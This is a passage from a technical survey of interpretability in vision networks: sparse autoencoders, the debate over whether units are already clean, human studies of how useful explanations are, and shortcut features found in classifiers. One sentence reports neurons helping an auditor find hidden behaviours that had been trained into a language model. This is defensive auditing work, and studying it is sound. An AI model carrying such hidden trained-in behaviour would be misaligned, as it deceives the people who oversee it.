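The sparse autoencoder, or SAE, became the main tool for unfolding, first in language models. An SAE is a second, much simpler network. Its input is the list of a layer's activations at one position, *x*, and its task is to rebuild that list from a dictionary of directions:

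x̂ = b + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i

Here d_i is the direction of entry *i*, f_i(x) is how active the entry is (never negative), and *b* is a constant. The dictionary has more entries than the layer has units, so there are many ways to rebuild the same list. Training chooses among them by minimising

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x) ‖d_i‖

The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second, an L1 penalty, increases with the total activity. A larger λ leads to fewer or weaker active entries.

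The cat face from the table above shows why the penalty can recover shared features. Its activity is (1, 1, 0, 0). An SAE with one entry per unit needs two active entries to represent it, so the penalty is (1 + 1)λ = 2λ. An SAE with an entry along the cat-face direction needs only that entry, and the penalty is λ times the length of the vector, √2λ or about 1.41λ. Over many photographs, the SAE reduces the penalty most by having an entry for each pattern that recurs.

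*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applies SAEs to the network where the problem started. Gorton trained one SAE for each of five early layers, with dictionaries two to eight times as large as the set of units they replaced. During training, each SAE processed five billion activations, taken from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph. To interpret a dictionary entry, Gorton used a visualisation and photographs from ten levels of activation, from near zero to the maximum, to avoid judging a feature only by its strongest activations.

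The early layers contain curve detectors, probably the best understood units in any CNN. Each responds to curves that face a certain way. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues' *Curve Detectors* (2020) concluded that these units have no meaningful second function and together span all orientations. Gorton measured their responses to artificial curves of many orientations and radii, and found gaps in the orientations they covered. Some SAE entries closely matched the known units, while others responded to curves at the orientations in the gaps. The two accounts can be reconciled because each unit also responds somewhat to neighbouring orientations, so the units together can span all orientations but respond weakly to some. At those orientations, the layer carries information about curves that no single unit shows.

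Gorton also found entries that seemed more specific than the units they came from. Earlier researchers had failed to categorise one unit, which separated into brightness gradients at several orientations, colour contrasts and other simple patterns. Another unit, which responded to boundaries with fur on one side, separated into a general boundary detector and one specifically for fur.

One "double curve" unit responds to curves in two very different orientations. Its three main entries were a detector for one curve, a detector for the other, and a double-curve detector much like the original unit. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with a larger λ. As λ rose, the double-curve entry weakened and the two single-curve entries grew stronger. This is consistent with two features sharing a unit, but it also means that the researcher's choice of λ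 affects how fully the SAE separates the two curves. If the network really uses double curves, a large enough λ might hide this.

Gorton offers these results as examples and does not try to show how typical they are. Training the same SAEs on an InceptionV1 with random weights would be a useful comparison, because an SAE will produce a dictionary for any network. InceptionV1 splits each of its later layers into branches with different filter sizes, and the original SAEs for two of these layers covered only one branch each to save computing power. Gorton later used SAEs trained on a whole layer to show that features often spread across branches. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the branch with 5 by 5 filters, and the curve detectors were among the most concentrated. An engineer who searched one branch for a fault could miss much of it.

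### The claim that units were clean all along

Nick Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In* and is now a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire. In October 2026, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata withdrew that paper's interpretation of unit 55 and of the car detector that seemed to spread into dog units, but not its broader claim that units form circuits which people can understand. Cammarata calls the essay "a working hypothesis" and argues in it that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. On this account, the network's late layers were hard to interpret because of flaws in the architecture, and weak interpretation tools made them look worse than they were.

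On the new reading, unit 55 detects a sharp V shape that opens outwards. A cat's face and the front of a car would both activate it because they share this shape. According to DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026), a Chinese report on the essay, the unit also responds to foxes' faces, rising flames and jets of water, while soft, round shapes suppress it.

高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, describes a possible cause of the earlier mistake. ImageNet contains many cats and dogs, so optimising an image to raise a unit's activation tends to add whiskers and fur, whatever the unit detects. The whiskers that had persuaded Olah and colleagues to rule out a shared property may have come from the method. Cammarata's team changed the regularisers so that synthesised images would activate the network much as real photographs do, which Geirhos and colleagues had found that earlier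 synthesised images did not. The team also looked at what suppresses a unit most, not only what activates it most.

The second technique needs care. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) reports that in InceptionV1's first layer, the images that suppress a unit most look like colour-reversed versions of those that activate it most. In late layers, the two kinds of image often have no visible relationship. A ReLU also outputs zero whether a picture suppresses the unit strongly or slightly, so later layers receive the same value in both cases. A contrast between V shapes and round shapes may help a person guess what unit 55 detects, but the network uses only the side that activates the unit.

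The jets of water are the best evidence that unit 55 detects V shapes. They look like neither cats nor cars, so a unit that detected cats and cars separately should not respond to them. But any two objects have something in common, and somebody who looks for long enough at the photographs that activate a unit most strongly will usually find a phrase that covers them all. A stricter test would use the phrase to predict responses to new photographs. If unit 55 detects V shapes, it should respond to open scissors and paper aeroplanes, and much less to a cat whose ears and face form no V. These results would establish the second of the six claims that an engineer needs, that the description holds on real images.

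Cammarata also reinterprets the car detector that seemed to spread into dog units. 高 explains that the team traced gradients through the circuit, switched off parts of it, and concluded that the supposed dog units detect whether an object, such as a car or a dog, faces the camera squarely and looks symmetrical. The superposition account required a later unit to recover a hidden car feature from that particular combination, but Cammarata says none does, and knows of no second published circuit of the same kind. This weakens the original evidence considerably, but it concerns one circuit and doesn't explain Gorton's additional curve detectors.

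For the remaining oddities, Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization", in which a unit first learns to respond to one thing during training and then extends to related things. In an illustration from 高, a unit for yellow rapeseed flowers might extend to other yellow things, then to round things, and also to dogs in fields of flowers. Someone who sees only the last extensions will think the combination is arbitrary. Calling a unit "clean" therefore means only that a person can follow why its responses belong together, even if it responds to several kinds of thing.

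### What changed in the network, and who judged it

The original researchers found almost no interpretable units in InceptionV1's last layer, and the usual estimate is 5%. With ordinary architectural improvements, and the same training data and model size, Cammarata finds that 99–100% of the units in that layer are "easily interpretable".

DeepTech identifies the improved network as ConvNeXt, a CNN design from 2022, and mentions its residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. InceptionV1 has none, so each of its layers has to pass on everything that later layers need. A residual connection carries the old information past the block, so the block's units can add something new. This might plausibly make the units easier to interpret.

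However, ConvNeXt differs from InceptionV1 in several other ways. It has 7 by 7 filters that each cover a single channel, and it uses a different activation function instead of the ReLU and a different method of normalisation. To find out which change made the units readable, researchers would have to add the changes one at a time, as Mishkin and colleagues did for accuracy.

The visualisation tools also changed. The researchers who found almost nothing readable in 2020 used older ones, and 高 reports that the original InceptionV1 also looks much more readable with the new ones. Some of the rise from 5% to 99% therefore comes from better tools. The architecture probably matters too, because Cammarata retrained the original design and still found its deep layers "messy". To measure the architecture's effect, somebody would have to examine both networks with the same tools, preferably without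 knowing which network each unit came from.

The percentage of readable units also depends on what counts as readable. Writing about language models, Cammarata says that the share of neurons with one job varies with how you treat weak activations and with "what you view as 'one thing'". Cammarata included a rough score in the essay because early readers wanted one, but advises against relying on it too heavily. The same caution applies to the figure for vision, since judges could disagree about whether "things that face the camera" is one job.

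For language models, Cammarata's team had a better test. One AI agent described a neuron, and another used only the description to write texts that should or should not activate it. DeepTech reports a trial with 200 randomly chosen neurons. Among the descriptions the team could evaluate, 76% of the texts meant to activate the neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of the similar texts meant not to. A version for ConvNeXt could have one person describe each unit and another choose new photographs from the description. Also testing random mixtures of units, like those in *Network Dissection*, would show how often the procedure produces a convincing description when there is no natural unit to describe.

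### Squeezing a layer to ten units

Cammarata tested superposition more directly. If networks share units among features because they have too few units, a severe shortage should produce a lot of sharing. So Cammarata cut 3b, an early layer of InceptionV1, from 480 units to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Layer 3b contains the best-known curve detectors and has no residual connection through which information could bypass it.

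As 高 describes them, all ten units were readable. One responded to curves and rings in general, replacing about ten detectors for separate angles. Two more responded to various kinds of circles. The network had adapted to the shortage by forming broader categories rather than arbitrary combinations. Cammarata saw a similar pattern when training versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes. Small networks had a single unit for cars, and larger ones had separate units for many kinds of car.

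The result is evidence against the idea that a crowded network always packs unrelated features together. But ten units may be too few for a fair test. Two random directions in a layer of *n* units overlap by about 1/√*n*, on a scale where 1 means they are identical, which is 0.05 for 480 units and 0.32 for ten. Features therefore interfere with each other more in a smaller layer, and the network gains less by making them share units. Curves are also very common in photographs, and sharing works best for rare features. Superposition could therefore be weak in the squeezed layer and still occur in a layer with hundreds of units and many rare features. A useful further test would be to cut the layer to 240 or 120 units.

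The essay also challenges SAEs. 高 reports that the features Cammarata obtained from SAEs responded to a range of inputs several times broader than the original neurons did. If that holds generally, part of what SAEs find may be an artefact of the method. In Gorton's examples, however, the SAE entries are narrower than the units. The two researchers did not compare the same units, and whether an SAE separates features or blurs them may depend on the layer, the size of the dictionary and λ.

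### The critics

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises MIT Technology Review's interview with Cammarata and the reactions it collected from other researchers. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the post little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and objected that the post misleads the public about the state of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture of interpretability.

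Hilton's objection concerns frontier language models and has little bearing on InceptionV1, which is much smaller. Potts's objection applies to vision as well. The V shape and the ten-unit layer are more than a hunch because other people can check them, but the general law that Cammarata infers from them goes well beyond a few units and two architectures. Nanda's reaction seems fair because, as Cammarata concedes, we don't yet know how much combinations of units matter. Even if every unit in a network has a good description, the network may still recognise a cow by a pattern across fifty units, and describing each unit wouldn't explain that pattern.

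Three studies from November 2026 tested related claims, but only in language models, so they can't settle what the units of a CNN do. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that most neurons in one model have a single dominant function. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 models and found that larger models need more neurons for each word or word fragment, up to about 286,000, but a smaller share of their total.

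### Where an engineer would look for the fault

The dispute matters for improvement because it determines what an engineer can safely change. Suppose that the four-unit network from earlier relies too much on car fronts. If the engineer deletes unit 1, the car-front detector stops working, but so do the detectors for cat faces and boats, because each needs both of its units. The engineer has to separate the feature first. An SAE with an entry for car fronts makes this possible, because the engineer can subtract that entry alone from the layer's activity:

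x' = x − f_car(x) d_car

A photograph of a car front then gives (0, 0, 0, 0), while a cat face still gives (1, 1, 0, 0). The method depends on the quality of the dictionary, because if the SAE's car-front entry also covers some boats, the change will damage the network's representation of those boats.

If the units are clean, the engineer can skip this step, read the descriptions and go straight to the unit at fault. That would save much work, but deleting the unit could still do harm. On Cammarata's reading, unit 55 has one function and supplies information about foxes, cars and flames. Switching it off to make a network rely less on the shape of car fronts would also remove a legitimate clue for recognising foxes. It would be better to change the weights that lead from unit 55 to the car label, which the engineer would have to find by following the circuit.

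Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that individual neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that others had trained into a language model. The auditor could compare each neuron with the same neuron before that training. But a CNN that learned to rely on grass in its initial training has no earlier version without the fault to compare against.

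Clean units and SAEs can both fail to separate things that appear together. If every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, nothing in training forces the network to distinguish the two, and one unit may respond to cows on grass as a single thing. An SAE may also merge them, even if the layer represents cow and grass in two independent directions. When both are present with strength 1, the penalty is 2λ for two separate entries but 1.41λ for one merged entry, and the reconstruction is perfect either way. The penalty that recovers a shared feature in the cat-face example is therefore lower here when the object is merged with its background. To separate them, the engineer needs photographs of cows without grass and of grass without cows.

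## Do people who see an explanation understand the feature?

A researcher who looks at pictures of a unit and calls it a "grass detector" may be wrong and never find out. Asking more people for their opinion doesn't solve this. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), for example, 16 students looked at pictures of features and said whether each one was interpretable ("Yes", "Maybe" or "No"). A student who mistakes a detector of green things for a detector of grass will still answer "Yes". A better test is to have people predict something the experimenter can check.

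### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, devised such a test for the channels of InceptionV1. The participant sees nine images that activate a channel very strongly and nine that activate it very weakly, then chooses which of two new photographs, one from each end of the scale, activates it strongly. If the strong images show meadows and football pitches and the weak ones show city streets, the participant should choose a golf course over a car park. Someone guessing would be right 50% of the time. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) describes a unit's score on this kind of test as the percentage of people who choose correctly, which avoids having to define "interpretable" in advance.

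In the first experiment, ten people who knew about CNNs judged 45 channels. They were right 92% of the time when the references were photographs, 82% when they were images synthesised with Olah and colleagues' 2017 method, and close to 50% with no references. When they answered correctly, they were also nearly four seconds faster with photographs. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a simple baseline and were surprised that they helped people more than the synthesised images did.

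A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 channels, gave the same ranking. Even with a single strong photograph, people answered correctly 73% of the time, compared with about 65% for a single synthesised image. Experts did no better than lay people. Publications often show hand-picked channels, but in the first experiment these were at most slightly easier than randomly chosen ones.

One could object that photographs had an unfair advantage, because participants were also choosing between two photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to know how a network treats natural images. That is reasonable, but a participant can choose correctly by noticing that a golf course looks like a football pitch, without knowing whether the channel detects grass, open space or the colour green.

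### Predicting the effect of a change

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) set a task closer to what an engineer needs. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, covering one square of each. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activate the unit, then had to choose the copy that activated it more. If the unit detects grass, that should be the copy with the grass still visible.

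The task tests Olah and colleagues' claim that synthesised images separate causes from correlations. If the claim is right, these images should help people with the task more than photographs do.

Reference images helped participants only slightly. Among 323 people tested online, those who saw no references were right 60% of the time, and those who saw references were right 66% to 68% of the time, whether the references were synthesised images, photographs or a mixture. Blurring everything in the photographs except the most important patch made no difference. Two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better, so carelessness among the participants is unlikely to explain the result.

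The participants without references beat 50% because units often respond to the main object in a photograph. Always choosing the copy in which that object is uncovered gives 63%. To find out what an explanation contributes, one has to subtract what people can do without it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the usefulness of an explanation in this way:

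utility = P(correct with explanation) − P(correct without explanation)

By this measure, reference photographs added about 40 points in the first task but only 6 or 7 in the second. People can recognise the sort of photograph that activates a unit and still have little idea which part of it matters. Results varied widely between units. People found a unit that seemed to respond to yellow and black easy, but they did little better than chance on most units. The test itself may have caused some of the errors, since a square of fixed size doesn't always cover the relevant part neatly.

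### Larger and more accurate networks

Networks have grown much larger since InceptionV1, and there are reasons to hope that this makes their units easier to understand. In a larger network, features don't have to share units as much, and networks trained on more data tend to make more human-like decisions. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested this by giving online participants the two-photograph task for 84 randomly chosen units from each of nine networks. The networks ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from about a million images to 400 million. Two were vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and let each patch use information from all the others, instead of sliding small filters across the image.

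With photographs as references, people scored about 80% for every network, although the networks' accuracy on ImageNet varied from about 60% to 85%. People scored slightly lower on ConvNeXt and the transformers than on InceptionV1. Synthesised images helped less than photographs for all seven CNNs. The researchers did not test synthesised images on the transformers because they found no justifiable way to make them.

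The ConvNeXt score fits poorly with Cammarata's finding that nearly all the units in the last layer of such a network are readable. Both results can be true, because Zimmermann and colleagues drew units from many layers and used older visualisations. But Cammarata's finding rests on a judgement of readability, whereas the 80% is the share of correct predictions by people who had no stake in the answer.

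People understood the units less well than even 80% accuracy suggests. The new photographs came from the extreme ends of the activation scale, which made the task as easy as possible. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task with less extreme photographs. In the mildest version, the strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile, so one photograph in a hundred activated the unit more. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs, and nearly to chance when they were synthesised images. Units that were easy in the original task were not reliably easy in the harder one.

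This result is unsurprising given Geirhos and colleagues' theorem, since two units can share their extreme images and differ everywhere in between. The harder test would be unfair, though, if moderate activations came from a separate kind of image that the references never showed. The researchers looked for separate peaks in the distribution of activations and found only one. This is some evidence against a separate kind of image, but it isn't conclusive, because quite different photographs can activate a unit equally.

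### Right answers without understanding

After Borowski and colleagues' experiment, a few participants said they had solved some trials by exclusion. If the weak references show city streets and one of the new photographs shows a car park, a participant can correctly choose the other photograph without knowing what the channel detects.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, measured how much this matters. For two of the nine networks, the CNN ResNet-50 and the transformer ViT-B/32, they kept the weak references but replaced the strong ones with photographs from the middle of each unit's ranking. Those photographs reveal almost nothing about what activates the unit, so people who relied on understanding should have scored 50%. Instead, 62 people scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 46 others scored 53.6% on ViT-B/32, both too far above 50% to be luck.

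The published scores had put ResNet-50 ahead. Two ways of correcting them give different results:

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Published score | 83% | 80% |
| Score with uninformative references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Published score minus this baseline | 23 points | 26 points |
| Estimated share of trials that people understood | 57.5% | 56.9% |

Colin and colleagues subtract the baseline, which puts ViT-B/32 ahead and reverses the ranking. The last row uses another reasonable assumption: that people understand a share *k* of the trials and do only as well as the baseline *b* on the rest. The score is then k + (1 − k)b, which gives

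k = (score − b) / (1 − b)

and the two networks come out almost equal. The reversal therefore depends on the method of correction, but ResNet-50's lead disappears either way.

The flaw also weakens the conclusion about scale. Nobody has measured the baselines of the other seven networks, and the two known ones differ by more than 6 points, so similar raw scores could hide real differences in either direction. Borowski and colleagues' main result is safer because photographs also beat synthesised images when participants saw no weak references and so could not answer by exclusion. The experiment with covered squares had a baseline from a group that saw no references.

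### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues then designed two tasks that participants could not solve by ruling out a wrong answer. They used sparse autoencoders, rather than single units, to get features from six vision transformers, and chose the features that mattered most to each network's classification of the same 559 photographs. For each feature, participants saw an image synthesised with MACO, nine photographs that strongly activated the feature, and heat maps showing where it was active in each photograph. In one task, they clicked where they thought the feature would be active in a new photograph. In the other, they described the feature in a sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

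A heat map of the new photograph supplies the correct answer for the clicks. Let *p* be the fraction of pixels that score lower than the clicked one, and *m* the fraction that score lower than the map's average. The click's score is

s = 0.5 × p/m, if p is less than m

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m), otherwise

If a feature is active in a small area, so that a fraction *m* = 0.8 of the pixels are below average, a click on a pixel more active than 90% of the pixels scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1/0.2 = 0.75. The formula is meant to give random clicks an average score of 0.5, but they average 0.75 − 0.5*m*, which is 0.35 in this example. This puts networks with small, concentrated features at a disadvantage, although they still did best.

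The descriptions receive two scores, plausibility and agreement. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, measures plausibility by comparing a description with the most active part of each of the nine photographs. Unrelated descriptions average 0.19 on this score. A language model measures agreement as the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

The table shows the results from the 377 participants who passed the quality checks. The first two networks learned from labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, which learn from much larger collections without a fixed list of labels and serve as a basis for many tasks. All but ViT-S are about the same size.

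| Network | Clicks | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (labelled photographs) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (labelled photographs) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People understood the features of ViT-B better than those of any foundation model, by all three measures. The size of the gap is less certain. When the researchers scored the same clicks against a second kind of heat map, ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell behind both DINOv3 and CLIP. The study also reports no control group that clicked without seeing an explanation. The earlier experiment with covered squares suggests that people may click on the main object when they are unsure, which would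 favour any network whose features tend to be active there. But ViT-B also led the foundation models on the written descriptions, which don't depend on clicks.

People's confidence was a poor measure of their understanding. They were most confident about DINOv2, which came last for clicks and agreement and second to last for plausibility. DINOv2 might well have ranked first in a survey that recorded only "Yes", "Maybe" or "No" answers.

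Colin and colleagues also compared readability with performance on ImageNet, on labelling every pixel of a scene, and on telling which patches belong to the same object. They found no significant correlation and concluded that capability and readability are largely independent. But they tested only six networks, so a correlation would have to reach about 0.8 to be significant, and the lack of one doesn't establish independence. On the first two tasks, all the correlations were negative, between −0.48 and −0.77, so there may be a real trade-off. On the third they were close to zero. The data do show that a more capable network isn't automatically more readable, as the nine-network study also found.

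The best predictor of readability was how concentrated a feature's activity was within the image, which correlated at 0.91 with the click scores. This makes sense, since a small active area gives people something definite to look at. But all six networks are transformers, and nobody has run the new tasks on CNNs, so the ranking may not hold for them. The control experiment did include a CNN, so the flaw in the older test does affect CNNs.

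### Computers as judges

Tests with human participants are expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing the roughly 7,000 units of InceptionV1 would cost about $25,000. Researchers therefore often judge sparse autoencoders by measures a computer can calculate, such as how few entries are active at once or how little the directions in the dictionary overlap.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, checked whether such measures reflect what people understand. They had one model caption small patches of photographs, then gave a language model the captions and a feature's activity in each patch. The language model explained the feature, and then it or a second language model used the explanation to predict the feature's activity in patches from other photographs. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted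 and actual activity. They validated this score in a study with people and then compared it with the usual measures, which did not correlate with it or with one another. A dictionary can therefore score well on the usual measures even if nobody can describe its features.

### Predicting what the classifier will decide

These tests concern single features, but a person may also want to predict the whole network's decisions. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether heat maps helped 1,150 online participants do this. Each participant studied five photographs with the classifier's answers and, in all but one group, heat maps. The participant then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new photographs, shown without heat maps because a map might reveal the answer. Each participant did this three times. A control group saw maps of eye-catching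 regions, made without the classifier.

There were three tasks. In the first, the classifier separated huskies from wolves partly by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, it separated two families of leaves that people can't easily tell apart by shape. In the third, it separated kit foxes from red foxes, and the researchers chose the photographs so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. The table gives accuracy relative to the group without maps, so 1 means the maps made no difference.

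| Heat map | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control (ignores the classifier) | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

Heat maps helped people predict the classifier's answers most on images of huskies and wolves. By the last round, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps predicted 84% of the answers correctly, compared with 63% for those who had seen none. Several methods also helped with leaves, though less, and no method helped with foxes.

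The usual test of faithfulness deletes the highest-scoring pixels without retraining the network. Results on this test did not predict which maps would be useful. The maps it rated most faithful were, if anything, slightly less useful, though this may reflect flaws in the test more than faithfulness itself.

Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed on foxes because they show which part of the image the network uses but not which property of that part matters. When a map marks the snow instead of the animal, the location is almost enough to work out the rule. With two kinds of fox, the maps may mark the ears in both, and the participant still doesn't know whether the network uses their length, shape or colour. Consistent with this, the maps helped less the more alike the marked regions of the two classes looked. Three tasks can't prove the explanation, because they differ in many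 other ways, but it implies that a more accurate heat map wouldn't have helped with the foxes.

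## Can an explanation expose a wrong feature that nobody suspected?

Participants were looking for a rule when they worked out from heat maps that a classifier recognised wolves partly by the snow. An engineer whose network does well on every test has no particular reason to look for one. Yet the network may depend on a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the training data but not where people will use the network. As with the cows and camels, testing on more pictures from the same source would not reveal this. An explanation would be most valuable here, but only if it can reveal the fault to someone who doesn't already know what it is.

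### The tag on the horse photographs

The best-known success comes from Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up tiny signals from its handler and audience (*Challenges and Prospects in Vision and Language Research*). Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older, non-CNN system that summarises hand-designed measurements of small image patches. They used PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes, and both classifiers had excellent test accuracy on horses.

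The heat maps came from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with a label's score and passes it back towards the pixels. Each neuron *j* divides its share R_j among its inputs in proportion to their contributions z_ij:

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) R_j

If a neuron's share is 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, those inputs receive 4 and 2. The pixels' scores add up to the label's score.

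On some horse photographs the deep network's map marked the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map marked the lower left corner. The corner contained a tag naming the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed. Cutting off the tag made the Fisher vector classifier much less confident in the label "horse", and pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed its answer from "car" to "horse". Removing the tag hardly changed the deep network's output.

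In this case the explanation came before any failed test, but the conditions were favourable. The tag was visible, sat in a corner and looked nothing like a horse, and the second classifier's maps provided a contrast.

Nobody can study thousands of heat maps one by one, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed a way to sort them, called spectral relevance analysis:

1. The computer makes a heat map for every photograph of a class.
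2. It shrinks the maps to the same small size.
3. It measures how similar the maps are to one another and groups them by spectral clustering.
4. It estimates how many distinct groups there are, and a person inspects them.

Suppose two of four maps mark the bottom left corner and the other two mark the centre, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0.1 between pairs. Spectral clustering builds a matrix with each map's total similarity to the others on the diagonal and the negative of each pairwise similarity elsewhere. The eigenvalues of this matrix are 0, 0.4, 2.2 and 2.2. The jump after the second value suggests two groups.

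The analysis grouped the horse photographs by what the classifier had relied on, which was the horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, or the tag. The tag photographs formed two groups, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones. The researchers already knew about the tag, but the analysis also exposed a fault in the deep network that they had missed when they looked through the heat maps of all 20 classes themselves. The network accepts only square pictures, so the software padded the edges of the others. Around aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and one group of heat maps highlighted these borders. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

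The padding is better evidence here than the tag because it involves a deep network and a fault that nobody suspected. But the method depends on the fault leaving a similar mark on many maps, and a person still had to recognise that the network shouldn't be using the borders.

### X-rays from other hospitals

In medical imaging, the warning came more often from a test than from an explanation. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained CNNs on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and tested them on X-rays from Indiana as well. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random patient with the disease gets a higher score than a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on both sources had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays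 from the same two places but 0.815 on those from Indiana.

The likely reason was that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without looking at the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861. A CNN could also identify which of the two places an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. To test whether networks exploited this, Zech and colleagues put together training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals:

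| Pneumonia rate in the training set | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more the hospital revealed about the diagnosis, the better the network looked at home and the worse it did elsewhere.

Zech and colleagues made the heat maps afterwards, for the network that identified hospitals. Some maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. But on average, the network could identify NIH with at least 95% certainty from any one of about 36 of an X-ray's 49 regions, so removing the token would not have hidden the hospital. Another CNN could tell Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department without error. The researchers found out why by looking at the X-rays themselves. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and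 one department's pictures were stored with black and white reversed.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) also began with a test on outside data. Like the developers of several published COVID-19 detectors, they took their positive and negative X-rays from different collections, so any difference between the collections, such as the style of lettering, predicted the diagnosis perfectly. Their CNNs had an AUC of 0.992 on new X-rays from the same collections but 0.76 on X-rays from Spanish hospitals, and so lost about half of their margin over guessing. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays fell from 0.995 to 0.70 when tested on the original collections. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays*, the team decided to look for the shortcuts after seeing such drops.

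The explanations then suggested which features might be wrong. Heat maps sometimes marked the lungs, but they frequently marked the letters that label the left or right side of the body. They also marked arrows, the edges of the image and the patient's shoulders. DeGrave and colleagues also trained generative networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. These networks changed the lungs, but they added or removed lettering and altered the borders as well.

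The researchers tested the suspected features by editing X-rays. In one test, they swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative X-ray. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative X-ray rose from about one in a million to almost 50%, and only 4 of 1,000 swaps of random patches raised it as much. The estimate for the positive X-ray was still about 99%. The marker therefore strongly affected the estimate for the negative X-ray, but the network had enough other evidence in the positive one without it.

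Outside tests can miss some shortcuts. Suppose that COVID-19 patients at every hospital are more often men, and that a network can recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray. The network may then do well everywhere without detecting the disease. DeGrave and colleagues showed that CNNs could recognise sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, at new hospitals too. They argue that explanation should be a prerequisite for clinical use. Their study supports using explanations alongside outside tests, but the networks had already failed those tests, so it doesn't show that heat maps alone would have revealed the problem. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a review from 2026, lists hospital identifiers and scanner properties among the shortcuts that medical models exploit.

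### Faults planted on purpose

We can't learn from published successes how often explanations miss a fault, because faults that everyone missed are never published. Researchers can instead plant a fault and check whether explanations reveal it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a CNN to separate birds from dogs after placing every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network could sort empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, so it had learned the planted fault.

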